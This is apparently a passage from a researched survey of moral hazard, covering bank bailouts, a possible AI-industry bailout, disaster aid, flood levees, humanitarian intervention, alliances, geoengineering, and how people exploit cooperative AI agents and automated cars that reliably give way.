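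Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, make the related argument that a rescuer who stops bank failures from spreading makes each bank's own precautions more valuable. Suppose a bank can spend money on checking its borrowers, but has a 40 per cent chance of failing anyway because other banks collapse. Checking can then benefit the bank only 60 per cent of the time, unless a rescuer stops the contagion. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that this effect matters most when the risk of contagion is high and the bank profits little from the rescue itself.

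These arguments depend on conditions that a real rescuer may not meet. A central bank has to tell bad luck from recklessness and then let reckless banks fail, which brings back the time inconsistency problem. Banks can also respond to a guarantee by borrowing more. In a model by Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, guarantees always increase risk-taking if banks can choose how much of their own capital to put at stake.

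### Banks that have reason to expect a rescue

Most banks never receive a written guarantee, so researchers have to estimate how likely banks think a rescue is. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, did this for German banks between 1995 and 2006. In all the rescues they studied, the money came from insurance funds run by banking associations, not the government. Regional politics still influenced the rescues. For example, troubled banks were less likely to get help during state election periods.

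Dam and Koetter used such differences to predict each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, then tested whether banks with better chances got into trouble more often. When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, from well below average to well above it, the chance of official distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. In one version of the calculation in their earlier working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), this meant the chance of rescue rising from 38 to 89 per cent. Even banks with a high chance of rescue therefore seem to have remained fairly careful.

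The estimate is valid only if regional politics affected banks' risk-taking only through the chance of rescue. That is questionable because local politicians often sat on the boards of German banks and could have influenced their lending directly. The measure of distress is also a problem because it counts banks that received new capital or had to merge with another bank. An association that helped readily might therefore record more distress even if its banks took no more risk. However, Dam and Koetter also found more bad loans at banks with better chances of rescue, which is hard to explain by how distress was measured.

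The financial crisis let researchers see how banks in the United States reacted to the government's decision to help. In October 2008 the Treasury began buying bank shares through the Capital Purchase Program, which eventually invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, identified which banks had applied and which ones officials had approved. Of the 521 publicly traded firms in their 2012 working paper, 416 had applied and 329 had won approval.

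After being approved for government aid, banks did not lend noticeably more than similar banks that officials had turned down, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also moved money from safe securities into risky ones. Their capital, which absorbs losses, grew by 13.6 per cent relative to their assets, so they looked safer by the ratios that regulators watch. But their estimated default risk rose by 21.4 per cent, because the added risk in their loans and investments outweighed the extra capital.

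The most useful comparison is between the firms that took the money and 51 that won approval but never took it. Duchin and Sosyura found that the 51 increased their risk about as much as the firms that took the money, so the extra cash and the rules that came with it cannot explain their increase. More plausibly, banks and their investors took approval as a sign that the government considered the banks worth saving. The approved banks also favoured investments that would do badly in a general downturn, as Farhi and Tirole's model would predict.

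Officials did not choose banks at random, however, and may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to allow for this by comparing banks in similar condition and using banks' connections to members of Congress, which affected approval. They left out 17 of the largest banks, partly because officials had pressed some of them to take part, but including those banks gave similar results. Esade's *Risky business* describes a later study of American banks from 1980 to 2014 by Del Viva and colleagues, which also concluded that bailouts encourage rescued banks to take risks.

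A rescue does not always lead banks to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite research by Berger and colleagues on Germany, where regulators forced weak banks to accept new capital and then watched them closely. Those banks generally became more cautious. They had learned that their regulator thought they were in trouble, whereas American banks approved for aid had learned that the government thought well of them.

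These studies show that some banks took more risk when they expected help, but none measures the offset for bailouts as a whole. To know whether rescues did more harm than good, researchers would also have to estimate how much damage the banks' failure would have caused.

### Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2008 the American authorities helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns by supporting its sale to a rival. In September they let Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, go bankrupt. Lehman's failure set off a panic in which lenders pulled back from sound institutions as well as weak ones. The prospect of losing their money should instead have made lenders pay more attention to the risks each bank was taking. The government rescued the insurer AIG within days and announced the Capital Purchase Program less than a month after Lehman's failure.

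Hett and Schmidt measured how investors' expectations of a rescue changed over these months. The price of a company's debt should respond to bad news about the company, especially a risky one, if investors think they could lose money, but much less if they expect a rescue. Hett and Schmidt found that this response, known as market discipline, weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman failed. The change was greatest for investment banks and large financial institutions. They found no comparable change for companies outside finance, so general market turmoil is unlikely to explain the result.

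Letting Lehman fail seems to have made later refusals less believable. Buchanan hoped that a Samaritan who refused once would teach others to take care, but investors also saw the damage the refusal caused and how quickly the government went back to rescuing banks. They could reasonably conclude that the government would not refuse again.

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after its customers rushed to withdraw their money. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. To stop the panic from spreading to other banks, the authorities announced two days after closing the bank that they would protect every depositor in full, but not the shareholders.

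After 2008, Congress set up a council of regulators to identify institutions whose failure could threaten the financial system. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, points out in an interview in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) that Silicon Valley Bank was not on anyone's list of such institutions. Its rescue gave large depositors at other medium-sized banks reason to expect the same treatment, and so less reason to check whether their own bank was safe.

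The run suggests that customers had not been relying on a government guarantee, since people who were sure of protection would have had little reason to run. That makes it harder to blame the bank's original mistakes on an expected rescue of these depositors. The rescue itself may have created an implicit guarantee for large deposits.

### Would governments rescue AI companies?

The same question has come up about companies spending heavily on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance the company's computing equipment. After a backlash, she withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

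A year later, some members of Congress tried to rule out such help in advance. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports on a draft House resolution, made public on 28 October 2026, whose main sponsors are the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. The draft says that Congress must refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory support to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and should help the people harmed instead. The sponsors had not yet introduced it, and it would not be binding even if the House passed it. A future Congress could ignore it in a crash, so lenders who already expect a rescue would have little reason to change their minds.

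Some of the conditions for collective moral hazard may be present in the AI industry. In Polychroniou's interview *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook for Bailing Out the AI Industry*, the economist Gerald Epstein says that the largest technology companies issued $120 billion of debt in 2025 and were heading towards $175 billion in 2026. Much of this money is going into similar data centres, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt many borrowers and their lenders at once. But companies would also make similar investments if they all believed that AI would be profitable, whether or not they expected a rescue.

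AI companies also differ from banks in important ways. Epstein says that no government safety net exists in advance for bets of this kind, though he expects strong pressure for a bailout if they fail. Ramzanali notes that nobody can start a bank run on OpenAI or Anthropic, because the public does not keep its savings there. A government would have more reason to act if the losses threatened the banks and investment funds that had lent to AI companies. Ramzanali is more worried about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks for data centres or overpriced government contracts.

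These predictions about what a government might do are not evidence that anyone is already taking more risk because of it. Friar's remark is weak evidence of an implicit guarantee, and may even be evidence against one. If lenders had already been sure that the government would repay OpenAI's debts, an official backstop would have done little to reduce its borrowing costs. The draft resolution shows that some politicians fear a bailout, but lenders may not expect one.

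The interest rates that lenders charge would be better evidence. If lenders expect a rescue, they should accept lower rates from large AI companies than from equally risky borrowers that the government would let fail. Those rates should also respond to news about the chance of a rescue, as the savings banks' rates did in 2001. Researchers could test this with Friar's remark and its withdrawal, if they can separate the effect on AI companies' borrowing costs from that of other news that week.

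## Evidence from disaster relief, flood defences and the protection of states

A family beside a river can insure its house against flooding, or go without and hope that the government will help if it floods. Going without for that reason is an example of charity hazard. Insurers know how much cover each household buys, so researchers can check whether households buy less when aid arrives.

### Flood insurance and crop insurance

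After a flood in the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives some households grants for uninsured losses, and the Small Business Administration offers homeowners low-interest loans. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compared both kinds of help with purchases of flood insurance between 2000 and 2011. Grants reduced the average amount of cover in the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. Loans had no systematic effect, perhaps because households have to repay them.

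The reduction was larger than the average flood grant of $2,984, but it was only about 3 per cent of the average cover, which was therefore around $150,000. A household that cuts its cover from $150,000 to $145,000 is worse off only if a flood does more than $145,000 of damage, so most of these households were still well insured.

Grants did not change how many households had insurance. Kousky and colleagues think this is probably because aid recipients have to buy a policy, and they do not know what would happen without that rule.

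The size of the grant also seems to matter. In an earlier study of Florida, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2013) found that cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest average grants and rose by more than $20,500 in the areas with the smallest. They suggest that people come to believe aid can replace insurance when grants are large, and learn that it can't when grants are small. FEMA grants are meant only to make a home safe and habitable, and the average repair grant was around $4,000, so many households may have expected more than they got.

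Such effects are hard to measure because insurance also affects aid. A town where few people have insurance needs more help after a flood, so low cover and large grants would go together even if nobody counted on government aid. The Florida study dealt with this by using differences in aid that came from politics. The federal government tends to give more disaster aid in election years and in places that could swing the result, and neither the timing of elections nor a place's electoral importance should affect demand for flood insurance except through aid.

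Other researchers have found the opposite. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that when a federal payout was available in a county, the number of flood policies rose by 5.2 per cent the next year and their total insured value by 4.6 per cent. An earlier comparison of American states by Browne and Hoyt (2000) also found that aid and insurance rose together. But floods also frighten people into buying insurance, and the rule that aid recipients must buy a policy raises the figures too.

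These studies measure what households do after receiving help, whereas charity hazard is about what they expect beforehand. American farmers are a better test because they can buy private crop insurance but have also received federal disaster aid often enough to form expectations about when it will come. Deryugina and Kirwan (2018), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, found that expecting a bailout substantially affected farmers' insurance decisions, and that farmers who expected aid used fewer inputs and later earned less from their crops.

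The finding about inputs matters because buying less insurance changes who pays for a flood or a drought, not how bad it is. Researchers have to look at what people do with their land to find out whether expected help increases the damage itself.

### Free firefighting

Fire crews can often stop a wildfire before it reaches a house, which nobody can do with a hurricane. Between 1985 and 2017, wildfires did $51 billion of property damage in the United States, and federal agencies spent $43 billion fighting them. Baylis and Boomhower (2019) report these figures in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, where they study how much of the spending benefited people who had built in dangerous places.

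They matched the spending records of six federal and state agencies to data on 18 million homes in the western states. Because where a fire starts is partly chance, they could estimate how much more the agencies spent when homes were nearby. Protecting homes accounted for most of the cost. Beyond the first few homes, additional homes added little, because a fire line or an aircraft costs about the same whether it protects fifty houses or five thousand. A lone house in a dry forest is therefore by far the most expensive to defend per home.

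For half of the 8.6 million homes near wild vegetation, the expected future cost of firefighting was less than $500, but in the most remote and fire-prone places it averaged 36 per cent of the home's value. A buyer there who pays $100,000 for a house also gets about $36,000 of protection from taxpayers. With that protection included, the full cost would be $136,000, so free firefighting amounts to a discount of about a quarter.

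Baylis and Boomhower then assumed, based on other housing research, that a 1 per cent discount leads to about 1 per cent more building. On that assumption, free firefighting increased the number of homes by up to 27 per cent in the most heavily subsidised places, and by 2.3 per cent, or about 84,000 homes, across all areas above the lowest class of fire hazard.

Nobody has observed those extra homes. The ideal test would compare places where crews defend houses with places where they let them burn, but Baylis and Boomhower knew of nowhere in the United States where crews let houses burn. The published version of their study, *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), no longer has "moral hazard" in its title and describes the behavioural responses only as potential. The size of the subsidy is well established, but the estimate of its effect on building depends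 on the assumption about prices.

It is also unclear how much free firefighting affects the care people take of houses they already own. Fire-resistant roofs and cleared brush make a house easier to save, but few owners take these precautions. They may be relying on the fire service, or they may not know how much the precautions help.

The government could hardly solve the problem by refusing to defend the houses, because defending a house that already stands is usually worth the money, even where building it was a mistake. This is the same time inconsistency as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Refusal would also hurt poor people most, since the average subsidy is larger in poorer areas than in richer ones.

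Firefighting also makes later fires harder to stop. According to Bayham et al. (2022), successful suppression kept fire out of American landscapes that had evolved with it, so dead wood and brush built up while people built more valuable property there. These changes matter mainly because crews cannot stop every fire.

### The flood that gets past the levee

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the land beside it, which makes floods rarer. Once people trust the levee, they build on that land, so a flood that breaks through does more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect and usually trace the idea to Gilbert White's work on American flood plains in the 1940s.

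In an invented example, a plain with 100 houses floods one year in ten. A new levee holds back every flood except the worst in a century.

| | Houses on the plain | Chance of a flood each year | Houses flooded at once | Houses flooded a year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Levee, no new building | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Levee, some new building | 500 | 1% | 500 | 5 |
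| Levee, heavy new building | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

With 500 houses, the offset is four ninths, and the levee still halves the average damage. With 1,000 houses, the offset is full and the average damage returns to its original level, but the damage now comes all at once, so ten times as many families need rescue, shelter and repairs in the same week. The extra building has also given 900 more households somewhere to live for most of a century.

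The levee also gives people less experience of floods. Over thirty years, a resident of the unprotected plain has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one flood, compared with 26 per cent behind the levee. Most residents behind the levee have therefore never had to move their furniture upstairs or decide when to leave.

New Orleans is the best-known case. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress authorised a large system of levees and floodwalls. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Raymond Burby, 2006) reports that the Army Corps of Engineers expected 79 per cent of the project's benefits to come from new development made possible by the protection. In the decade after the project began, about 47,000 housing units went up in Jefferson Parish and 29,000 in Orleans Parish. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke the defences in dozens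 of places. Water covered about 80 per cent of the city, and more than 1,000 people died in Louisiana.

The levees only partly explain the building, since suburbs were growing around most American cities at the time. Some of the floodwalls also failed before the water reached the top, so residents had been relying on weaker protection than they had been promised. But the Corps had anticipated the new development and counted it as a benefit, which it would have been if the walls had held.

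A levee along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows a more direct comparison, because people with different levels of protection have lived near each other since the 1960s. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) found that population density had grown faster where protection was better. When the river flooded in 2017, a smaller share of the people exposed died in the less protected areas, where people are used to flooding. One flood in one country can't show how common this is, and the areas may differ in other ways. Still, the findings suggest that protection can draw more people into danger and lead them to lose the habits they need when it fails.

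### Foreign aid and disaster preparation

Governments build most flood defences, and some governments can expect outside help after a disaster. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch killed 5,600 people in Honduras and did about $3.8 billion of damage. Official development aid to the country rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999. Honduras plainly needed the money, but a government that has seen such help arrive may spend less on preparing for the next storm.

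Aid can affect preparation in several ways at once. Suppose a government plans storm shelters for 50,000 people, and a foreign donor then builds enough for 20,000. If the government keeps to its plan, there will be room for 70,000. It may instead build for only 30,000 and spend the savings elsewhere, which leaves the total at 50,000, the same as without the donor. If it also expects generous relief after a storm, it may build for only 20,000, which leaves room for 40,000, fewer than without the donor.

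Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, studied 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They concluded that past aid weakened governments' incentives to protect their people, particularly in poorer countries with weaker political institutions. They based this on how often disasters occurred and how many people died. Preparation can affect both, because a storm that a country handles well may not do enough harm to count as a disaster.

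Their earlier paper, *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (2009), gives reasons for caution. In data from 1980 to 2002, more aid was associated with more deaths from storms, but the main results for floods and earthquakes were not statistically significant. The difference could be real, since a government can save many lives in a storm just by passing on a forecast, while most people in a poor country cannot afford earthquake-proof buildings. But the storm result disappeared when the researchers controlled for colonial history. In one analysis of floods, aid raised the chance that at least one person would die but reduced the total number of deaths.

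Death tolls also do not measure preparation directly. A country with many deaths may have neglected its shelters because it expected aid, or it may have lacked competent officials and received aid for that reason. Raschky and Schwindt tried to separate these explanations by using differences in aid linked to a country's oil and gas reserves and to how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations. However, oil wealth may affect how well a government prepares for disasters even if it receives no aid.

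Relief is also less dependable than the theory suggests. In *Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation*, Arezki, Camara and colleagues followed 20 donor countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that aid rose only briefly after disasters, with a disproportionate share going to middle-income countries. Yet Raschky and Schwindt found the stronger effect in poorer countries, which would have less reason to neglect their defences if governments responded only to the help they could realistically expect.

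A neglectful government also differs from the reckless hiker because the officials who decide against a shelter are seldom the people who drown without one. The residual loss therefore gives those officials less reason to be careful than it would give someone deciding for himself.

### Rebels who hope for intervention

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that outside powers who promise to protect civilians from mass killing may encourage rebellions that provoke it. A weak group would normally hesitate to take up arms against a state that might retaliate against the group's civilians. If its leaders expect foreign forces to intervene, rebellion looks more likely to succeed and less likely to end in disaster. But intervention usually comes too late to prevent the retaliation, so Kuperman compares it to an imperfect insurance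 policy.

Kuperman's main cases are Bosnia and Kosovo. In Bosnia, Muslim leaders pressed ahead with independence from Yugoslavia in 1992 although Serb forces were much better armed. He argues that they expected international recognition and support to make up for their weakness. The war killed about 100,000 people, and NATO did not intervene decisively until 1995.

Most ethnic Albanians in Kosovo resisted Serbian rule non-violently for much of the 1990s. Then the Kosovo Liberation Army, a small guerrilla group, began to attack Serbian police, and Serbian forces retaliated against Albanian villages. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, and Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of the province before they withdrew. Hashim Thaçi, one of the guerrilla leaders, later told the BBC that the group had known its attacks would bring reprisals against civilians.

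Kuperman's critics dispute the motive. In *Illusions of Moral Hazard* (2005), Jon Western argues that fear explains the Bosnian decision better than any hope of rescue. Bosnia's Muslims had watched Serb forces attack Croatia in 1991 and had good reason to think staying in a Serb-dominated Yugoslavia would not keep them safe. If people expect violence whatever they do, a rescuer is not their reason for taking a risk, even if they would welcome one.

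Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams (2012), in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard*, question the wider evidence. Outside powers rarely intervene with force, so a rebel who counted on their help would usually not get it. Bellamy and Williams also did not find that rebellion and mass killing had become more common because of the "responsibility to protect", a principle United Nations members endorsed in 2005, under which other countries should act when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities.

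Kuperman's account is more convincing for Kosovo, where the guerrillas had a non-violent alternative and a leader's words show that they foresaw the reprisals. But foreseeing reprisals does not mean they started the war to bring about a NATO bombing campaign. Researchers also cannot tell from two wars how often the hope of intervention leads to rebellion. They would need to count the groups that had the same hope but stayed at peace.

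### Allies under a guarantee

A written promise to defend another country is easier to study, because historians have recorded hundreds of alliances and the disputes that followed. Such a promise might make the protected country bolder with its neighbours, but it should also make the neighbours more reluctant to attack. The usual cautionary example of such boldness is Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia three weeks after Germany promised to support it in July 1914, a promise known as the "blank cheque".

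The effect of an alliance on disputes seems to depend heavily on its terms. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) studied disputes between 1816 and 1944. Countries were less likely to start a dispute with a state whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if their own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral.

In *Defense Pacts*, Jesse Johnson and Leeds (2011) tested directly whether promises of defence embolden the countries that receive them. Countries with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. This may be partly because governments avoid the allies most likely to drag them into a war. Defence pacts also usually apply when a member is attacked, so a country that starts a war cannot be sure of help.

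American experience is similar. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Michael Beckley, 2015) examined US military disputes between 1948 and 2010 and found at most five in which alliances had drawn the country in. These include two crises over Taiwan and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. But Beckley measured how often the United States ended up in a conflict, so allies may still have behaved more boldly in quarrels that it stayed out of.

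### A backstop for the climate

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. If countries kept emitting while relying on it and it then failed, much of the warming it had held back would arrive within a few years, like floodwater when a levee breaks. Many scientists have worried that merely discussing the idea could make people less willing to cut emissions.

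There is some evidence for this worry. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), Raimi and colleagues gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. Support for cutting emissions fell when the description presented geoengineering as a major solution.

But a German experiment with real money at stake found the opposite. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 participants the chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere bought more offsets than those who had not. The data suggest that the informed participants saw the technology as a threat, much as some drug users dread being given naloxone.

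Neither experiment can settle how people would behave if geoengineering existed and had worked for twenty years, because participants were reacting to a short description of something untried. Governments and energy companies, which have far more influence over emissions than households do, may also respond differently.

Fear of moral hazard can do harm even when people would not have taken less care. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop and so held back from using it, although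 using it would have left everyone better off.

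## How people treat machines that reliably give way or step in

Researchers have used laboratory games and traffic recordings to find out whether people take advantage of machines that cooperate or give way. They have also studied whether drivers pay less attention when a car can brake or steer for them.

### Games against a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues paid people recruited online to play short games with either a stranger or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player could stop at once, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player who took the 100 points earned 60 cents more than one who chose 70 each.

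Seventy-five per cent of second players chose the even split when the first player was a person, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI agent. Beforehand, 83 per cent had expected the AI agent to cooperate and 79 per cent had expected a person to, so they had not thought worse of the machine. Karpus and colleagues use the term "algorithm exploitation" for people's greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human.

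They found similar differences in other games, though not in all of them. The table gives the share of players who cooperated.

| Game | With a person | With an AI agent | Does betraying a cooperative partner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | Yes |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | No |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% | Yes |

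In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Chicken is similar, except that mutual betrayal is the worst result for both, as when two drivers race towards each other and neither swerves.

The Stag Hunt tests whether people want to beat a machine. A player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 50 points instead of 100, but the partner gets nothing, so someone who cared most about winning would accept the smaller prize. Players betrayed AI agents only slightly more often than they betrayed people, and the difference could have been chance, so they seem to have exploited machines for the money rather than to beat them.

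Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to make the partner's kindness unmistakable. The partner takes a risk for the participant's benefit and cannot earn more by doing so. The participant can then share $2 equally or keep it all. Among participants with a human partner, 57 per cent kept everything, compared with 78 per cent of those with an AI partner. People who kept the money also felt less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

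Participants may have exploited the AI agents because doing so hurt nobody, since the agents had no use for money. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution. Participants still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. But an unnamed institution is a remote victim, and the researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently if a particular person stood to lose.

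Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested this with an artificial agent that played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a human. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person, unlike the Americans in the earlier experiment. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to betray it when they expected it to cooperate. Playing for a human may have protected the agent at first, but not after several rounds.

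These experiments are hard to compare because researchers treat the machine's winnings differently. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a review of more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines, found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to the winnings and what participants knew about them. A player who thinks no one will get the money has less reason to leave any for the machine than one who thinks it will go to a student in the next room.

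People also seem to treat machines better when they can talk with them. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Rahwan and Hu, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which agents built on language models could overcome people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. In the laboratory study *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people exchanged messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated often, and at first about as much as pairs of humans in an earlier experiment. People therefore do not always exploit machines, though a car in traffic has little chance to talk with the people around it.

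### Japan and the United States

Most of these experiments took place in Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the 2021 study (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*).

In the Trust game, 56 per cent of Japanese second players shared with an AI agent and 66 per cent with a person. The gap was much larger among Americans, at 34 and 75 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese players cooperated about equally with both, at 41 and 42 per cent.

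Karpus and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. When they pooled the most relevant choices from both games, 61 per cent of Japanese participants had cooperated with AI agents and 69 per cent with people. A study like theirs would have only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. They have better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

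The two groups also differed in how guilty they felt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who exploited a person. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5, and those who exploited a person felt about as guilty. Guilt may have held the Japanese participants back, but people who exploit a partner may also differ in other ways from people who do not. The researchers suggest that Japanese participants may be more inclined to believe that machines have feelings, more worried about their reputation, or more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's winnings, but they did not test these explanations.

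People's willingness to exploit a cooperative machine in these games is only limited evidence that they would risk their lives because they expect a machine to save them. The second player in the Trust game already knows that his partner has cooperated, so he can take an extra 60 cents without risk. Someone who climbs a harder route because he expects a rescue may die if he is wrong.

The first player in the Trust game is more like the climber, since he loses his safe 30 points if his partner lets him down. Americans took this chance about as often with an AI agent (78 per cent) as with a person (74 per cent). But the researchers had set the AI agents to cooperate exactly as often as people did, so the games don't measure how much people would stake on a machine that had never let anyone down.

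### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

In UC Santa Cruz's article *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies researcher at the university, compares crossing a road to the game of Chicken. Drivers rarely want to hit anyone, but pedestrians stay on the pavement because they can't be sure that a particular driver is sober and watching the road. An automated car that always gives way removes most of that doubt, so pedestrians can step out and make it stop.

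Suppose a pedestrian would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit to avoid a short wait. He waits if human drivers fail to stop for one in 1,000 people who step out, but he crosses if automated cars fail to stop for only one in a million. His risk has risen from almost nothing to one in a million, but by his own standards he is better off. The car's passengers are worse off, because they lose ten minutes if 60 pedestrians do this along the route and each stop takes ten seconds.

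When a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car that reliably gives way, the two are playing Buchanan's passive game, with the car as the helper and the pedestrian moving first. Millard-Ball imagines that for the passenger this would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

He sees some good in this. Streets are pleasant for pedestrians when they can cross at will, and planners could build on that by giving them more room. Planners could also fence off the pavements and punish jaywalkers to keep traffic moving. The delays might discourage people from using automated cars at all. If so, the cars that pedestrians had exploited would disappear from the road, along with the benefits of their safer driving.

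In the extreme case, a machine that gives way to everyone in a crowded place never gets anywhere. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review by researchers at Leeds and Lincoln, describes a possible solution. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot, and at every step each chooses to go slowly or fast. Slowing down delays them a little, while a collision is far worse. A car that plays this game optimally will occasionally not give way, and a few of those encounters end in a collision. Some pedestrians wait because of the small chance of being hit.

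In the pedestrian example, an automated car could restore pedestrians' old behaviour by failing to stop for slightly more than one person in 100,000. But the manufacturer would then be programming its cars to hit people who could have been saved, so the review also considers threats milder than a crash. Another awkward result of the model is that the side that would suffer more in a collision gives way more often, which gives heavy vehicles an advantage over people on foot.

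These are predictions about how rational pedestrians would behave. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment with actual drivers. Fifty New Yorkers wearing virtual-reality headsets met automated cars at a junction. One type of car always gave way, another never did, and a third imitated human drivers.

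When the automated car had the right of way, drivers still went first in 54 of 75 trials with the car that always gave way and 34 of 75 with the car that imitated humans. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because going first is sensible when the other car has stopped and is waiting. At a junction where neither car clearly had priority, drivers also accelerated earlier when facing the car that always gave way. But that comparison used only trials in which the automated car crossed first, at most 13 of them with the car that always gave way.

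### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published recordings of the traffic around its cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses them to compare how closely human drivers pull in front of Waymos and human-driven cars. The paper identifies 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of nearby human drivers in 25,906 short recordings.

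When a car cut in, the median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver, but the very smallest gaps were less common in front of a Waymo.

| Gap when cutting in | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo, squeezing in because they know it will brake and won't speed up to block them. Or they may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and correctly concluded that a shorter gap in front of it is safe. Both explanations could apply to the same driver.

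Under the second reading, this would be an ordinary case of partial risk compensation. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres a second. If an automated car reacted half a second sooner than a person, it would begin to brake 7 metres earlier. A driver who cut in 2 metres closer would use up less than a third of the added safety. The drivers in Evans's test-track example used about three quarters of theirs. The half-second is an assumption, and Alhuraish and colleagues did not measure whether crashes became more or less common.

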